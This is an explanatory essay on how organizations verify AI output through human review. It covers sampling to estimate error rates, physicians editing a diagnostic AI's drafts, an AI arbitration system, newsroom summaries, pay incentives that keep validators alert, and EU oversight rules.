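Validators often receive AI output in a form that nobody could check well. In Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an engineer describes an AI agent that spent five minutes documenting an old business program and produced more than 2,500 words. The client's experts scanned the first 10 to 20 lines and said that it looked good at first glance. The engineer points out that the parts that are easy to verify are usually easy for the model to get right, so the opening lines were weak evidence about the rest.

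The engineer's remedy is to list the business rules the agent extracted and have an expert confirm or correct each one. Separate software checks whether the document covers the whole program, since an expert working through a list will not notice a missing rule. The engineer says this takes the expert no longer than reading the document, but offers no measurements.

Escalation depends on what Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, calls a "third skill" in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. It is separate from reviewing AI output and from fixing it. A radiologist who knows which conditions the system reads badly can step in for those and leave it alone on others. A less expert person can do the same if someone else has written a list of those conditions. But an organization shouldn't assume that people with similar qualifications will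 check with similar care. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* presents a mathematical model in which arbitrarily small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead them to behave in sharply different ways.

### What a clean sample proves

To measure how often a system is wrong, an organization can have experts grade a random sample of its answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n answers contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty. The solution is approximately

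p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If experts find no errors in 300 random answers, the organization can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%.

Even a system that errs 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without a mistake. If the graders find one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, to about 2.1%.

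The calculation assumes that the graders would have recognized any error. If they recognize only half, 300 clean answers support an error rate under 2%, not under 1%. If they recognize 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, the limit is about 2.3%. If the system makes a kind of mistake that no grader can detect, a clean sample of any size provides no evidence about it. Graders therefore need better evidence than ordinary reviewers have, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a fresh search of the law.

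Better evidence takes time, which is a reason to check a few cases deeply. Suppose a system gives 3,000 answers a month, 1% of them wrong, and an organization has 100 hours of expert time to check them. The experts can spend two minutes on every answer or 20 minutes on each of 300. If the quick checks catch a tenth of the 30 errors, they find about 3. The deep checks find about the same number, because the sample contains only 3 errors on average. But if the quick reviewers wrongly override 1% of the right answers, they also spoil about 30 of them. Deep checks have the further advantage of giving the organization a credible estimate of the error rate, which it can't get from 3,000 quick approvals.

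Sampling doesn't catch errors outside the sample, so it can't replace individual checks where one mistake could kill someone. It also provides weak evidence about rare events and small groups. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in 10,000 answers, graders would need to check 30,000 answers and find no such error. If only 15 of the 300 sampled scans are of children, finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the error rate for children is below about 18%. The results also apply only to the system that was sampled, so the organization has to start again when the developer changes the model.

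Relins and Birks raise a more basic difficulty. A general-purpose system writes open-ended analysis, which often has no settled standard of correctness, so graders may not agree on what counts as an error. An organization can avoid part of this problem by defining a narrower failure in advance, such as "left out a fact that would have changed the decision", and having graders measure how often it happens, but this does not measure slant or emphasis.

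### Physicians who edit an AI's drafts

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Google researchers of an arrangement that gives a physician several of the five jobs at once. In 60 simulated cases, an AI system called g-AMIE interviewed patient actors by text but was not allowed to give them advice. It then drafted a medical note with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could read the transcript, edit the draft, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The physicians did not know whether the AI or another clinician had done the interview.

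The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Independent physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and found that the edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it. The published percentages correspond to 13 cases in which the diagnosis got worse, 4 in which it improved and 43 in which the edits made no difference.

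The same physicians did better at checking evidence. The AI's notes sometimes contained invented details or left out something the patient had said, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected the inventions. The transcript was beside the note on the screen, so anyone who could read both could compare them. The screen showed nothing that would let the physicians check as directly whether one diagnosis was more likely than another. The results suggest that a clinic using such a system should ask its physicians to check the facts in every note and, when they favor a different diagnosis, to record it as a disagreement and order a test rather than simply overwrite the draft.

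The raters may have been too harsh on the edits. Some physicians rewrote notes for billing or other readers, and the raters may have judged the notes for a different purpose. In interviews, the physicians also said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient and escalate care. But Sánchez describes a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning with a similar result. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%.

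Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The physicians still found it tiring, partly because the AI wrote longer notes than the human clinicians did. With shorter notes to review, the physicians could probably have made fewer edits and used their time better, since many of their changes only cut words.

### An arbitrator who signs the award

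In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI system that drafts decisions, called awards, in two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarizes them, and each party can correct the summaries. The system then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues.

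This design has the parties check the summaries first, which suits them because a builder knows better than anyone whether a summary omits one of the builder's claims. But the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator checks the reasoning. The losing side would have the strongest motive to find a mistake in it, as an opponent does in a debate. Showing both sides the draft would slow the process and encourage them to reargue the case, but it might be worth doing for the passages that decide the outcome.

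The arbitrator's check also matters more than a trial judge's, because courts can rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that an invented citation alone would overturn an award (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

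No published figures show how well the arrangement works. The association advertises decisions 20% to 25% faster and savings of at least 35%, numbers that Faegre Drinker's *use of ai in arbitral institutions* traces to early testing. The association also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a time saving of more than 25% in nearly every case. As of March 2026 the system had not issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin recalls testing the system's output in 2025 with a group of experienced construction lawyers and coming to trust it, but does not say how many errors they found. The useful figures would be how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome, and how often a second arbitrator who has not seen the draft reaches the same result.

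### A reporter who knows the story

At the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende, an AI system writes short versions of finished articles. The reporter who wrote the article checks the short version, and then an editor does. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), the paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes a few seconds to two minutes and the second check takes another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten AI versions needs a fix, usually for grammar or a missed main point, and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way.

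These are one editor's guesses, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund his research centre. Even so, they are plausible, because the reporter has just done the research and can spot an omission as easily as a false statement. The reporter doesn't face the expertise gap that radiologists do, and the arrangement would work less well if the newspaper gave the checking to someone who hadn't read the article.

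VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses a second AI model to check the first. The first model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day, and the second checks them before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This saves journalists from reading some bad suggestions, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many rejected suggestions were bad or how many bad ones passed.

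Office workers seem to lose more time. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees in which rework consumed nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. In another survey, workers spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, suggests one cause. People usually know when something they are writing is done, but "when to stop verification is less obvious", because they don't know whether an error exists or what it would look like. Wilkins's conclusion that checking cancels out AI's benefits is too strong, since Bergens Tidende appears to save time. But Feigh's point suggests that an organization should tell reviewers when they may stop, for example after confirming every figure and quotation.

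### Paying people to stay alert

*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit on a review team's time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of answers, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. Five people who can each review for 30 hours a week have 150 hours, enough for 450 answers at 20 minutes each. If the system produces 900 answers a week, the team can either review only half of them or spend ten minutes on each.

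Studies of patent offices show that when examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more and weaker patents. Hiring helps temporarily. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the team's capacity postpones a shortage of checking time by about 2.6 years.

Even reviewers with enough time need a reason to check carefully. Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, also of Wharton, showed that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI improves, because a reviewer who seldom finds an error gains little by looking for one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes this result, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

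Here is an example of their model with invented costs. An employer pays R dollars for every answer that turns out right. The system errs with probability p. A validator who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, corrects a share e of the errors, and the effort costs the validator the equivalent of 10e² dollars. The validator will increase e until a little more effort costs as much as it earns, which happens when

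R × p = 20e.

To get someone to catch half of the errors (e = 0.5), the employer must therefore pay 10/p dollars for each right answer.

| System's error rate | Payment needed per right answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | $50 |
| 5% | $200 |
| 1% | $1,000 |

The effort costs the validator only $2.50 in every row. Nearly all of the money rewards the validator for answers the system got right by itself. Paying based on random spot checks has the same fault, since most of the checked answers were right before the validator saw them. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on observed accuracy must rise without limit as errors become rarer, although a well-designed one may rise more slowly.

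Their solution is to pay a bonus for correcting planted errors. If one answer in 20 contains a planted error and correcting it earns $200, the validator in the example again catches half the errors. This costs the employer an average of $5 per answer, however accurate the system is. The method works only if validators can't tell planted errors from real ones.

The model also assumes that validators never change a right answer to a wrong one, which the studies of radiologists and lawyers contradict. A bonus for corrections alone could make validators too suspicious. An employer should therefore include some answers already confirmed to be right among those that validators check, and reduce the bonus when a validator overrides them.

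Wharton's summary lists other ways a rational manager might respond, including accepting the occasional failure or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Planting errors is better than buying a worse system, because the organization can remove planted errors before anyone acts on them. A more attractive suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Workers' effort depends on their beliefs about the system as well as their pay. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that how workers misjudge a system's ability affects their effort, and therefore whether a better system improves joint results. Publishing the error rates from an organization's samples helps validators decide where to focus.

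### Keeping the ability to check

A validator's skill may also decline. The main clinical evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors did worse without AI after they began using it routinely. Margondai and colleagues list the objections to it. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after routine AI use began differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had lost skill. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

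Research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If the same is true of validators, they may still read scans or contracts competently but lose the ability to recognize when the system has gone wrong.

The usual remedy is to take the AI away from time to time, as Wharton's Sonny Tambe suggested in the discussion with Cachon. This makes results worse when the AI helps. In a randomized trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. If those rates held, doctors would miss growths in about 14 more patients for every 100 practice sessions without AI, although most of the growths would be small. Another trial found no benefit from the same kind of AI. A hospital can keep any benefit from the AI by having doctors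 who read images record their own answer before they see the system's, or by running practice sessions on old cases.

Validators can also learn from AI. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that the comparison may not hold, because a calculator takes over the arithmetic while a generative system can take over the reasoning. Whether a validator learns probably depends on how the work is organized. People learn from a system's answer if they try the case first and later find out who was right, but they learn little if they approve a finished draft and never find out whether it was correct.

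The physicians in the Google study often deleted g-AMIE's justification for its diagnosis to make the note shorter. That made sense for the note's reader, but a trainee would have wanted the justification. A clinic could store it separately and show it to trainees after they had made their own diagnosis.

The deep checks described above would be good teaching material, because each one pairs a system's answer with a well-established correct one. They would be especially useful to beginners, who may never do the routine work that taught older validators. General AI training is not a substitute. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model.

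### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI used to help judges apply the law, or used similarly in arbitration, so a European version of the AI Arbitrator could fall under it. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a company could meet many of these requirements on paper without learning how many errors its overseers find.

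The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. An organization should check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply to its kind of system.

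American bank regulators took a different approach in guidance they issued in 2011. They asked banks to have their mathematical models validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in the result. These validators were to test the model, compare its predictions with outcomes, and have enough standing to force changes. They would measure the model's error rate rather than approve its answers one at a time. This approach works better for a lending model, whose predictions a bank can compare with actual defaults, than for a system that writes legal arguments.

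Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for such oversight. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies assign them. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The sampling and planted errors described above can produce that evidence, and a regulator could ask for the results instead of a description of the procedure.

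### Responsibility and control

Organizations have good reasons to keep a responsible person even where that person makes the answers no more accurate. The person can explain and reconsider decisions and, with real authority, may also seek out information that the system never had. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses economic research in which an organization does best to leave decisions with people for this last reason, even though the AI predicts better. For example, a doctor has more reason to phone the patient when making the decision than when only forwarding the system's.

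Some decisions may not be valid unless a person approves them. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that an arbitration award might be unenforceable in the United States if no human had signed off on it. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

The objection is that such a person may take the blame for mistakes they could not have prevented, the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. A signature is weak evidence of who made the decision. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors. Blame can also distort the work. A physician who will be blamed for a missed diagnosis but not for an unnecessary referral has a reason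 to add referrals to every draft, even when patients don't need them.

An organization can address much of this objection by matching each person's responsibility to what they control. The reporter in Bergen can fairly answer for a summary of their own article. An arbitrator can answer for having read the evidence on the disputed points, and can show this by recording a provisional view before opening the draft award. A radiologist who gets two minutes per scan should not answer for a tumour that no radiologist could see. The executive who bought the system, set the two-minute limit and decided whether to pay for follow-up scans had far more control over that outcome, so that executive should sign for the system's measured error rate and have the power to switch it off.
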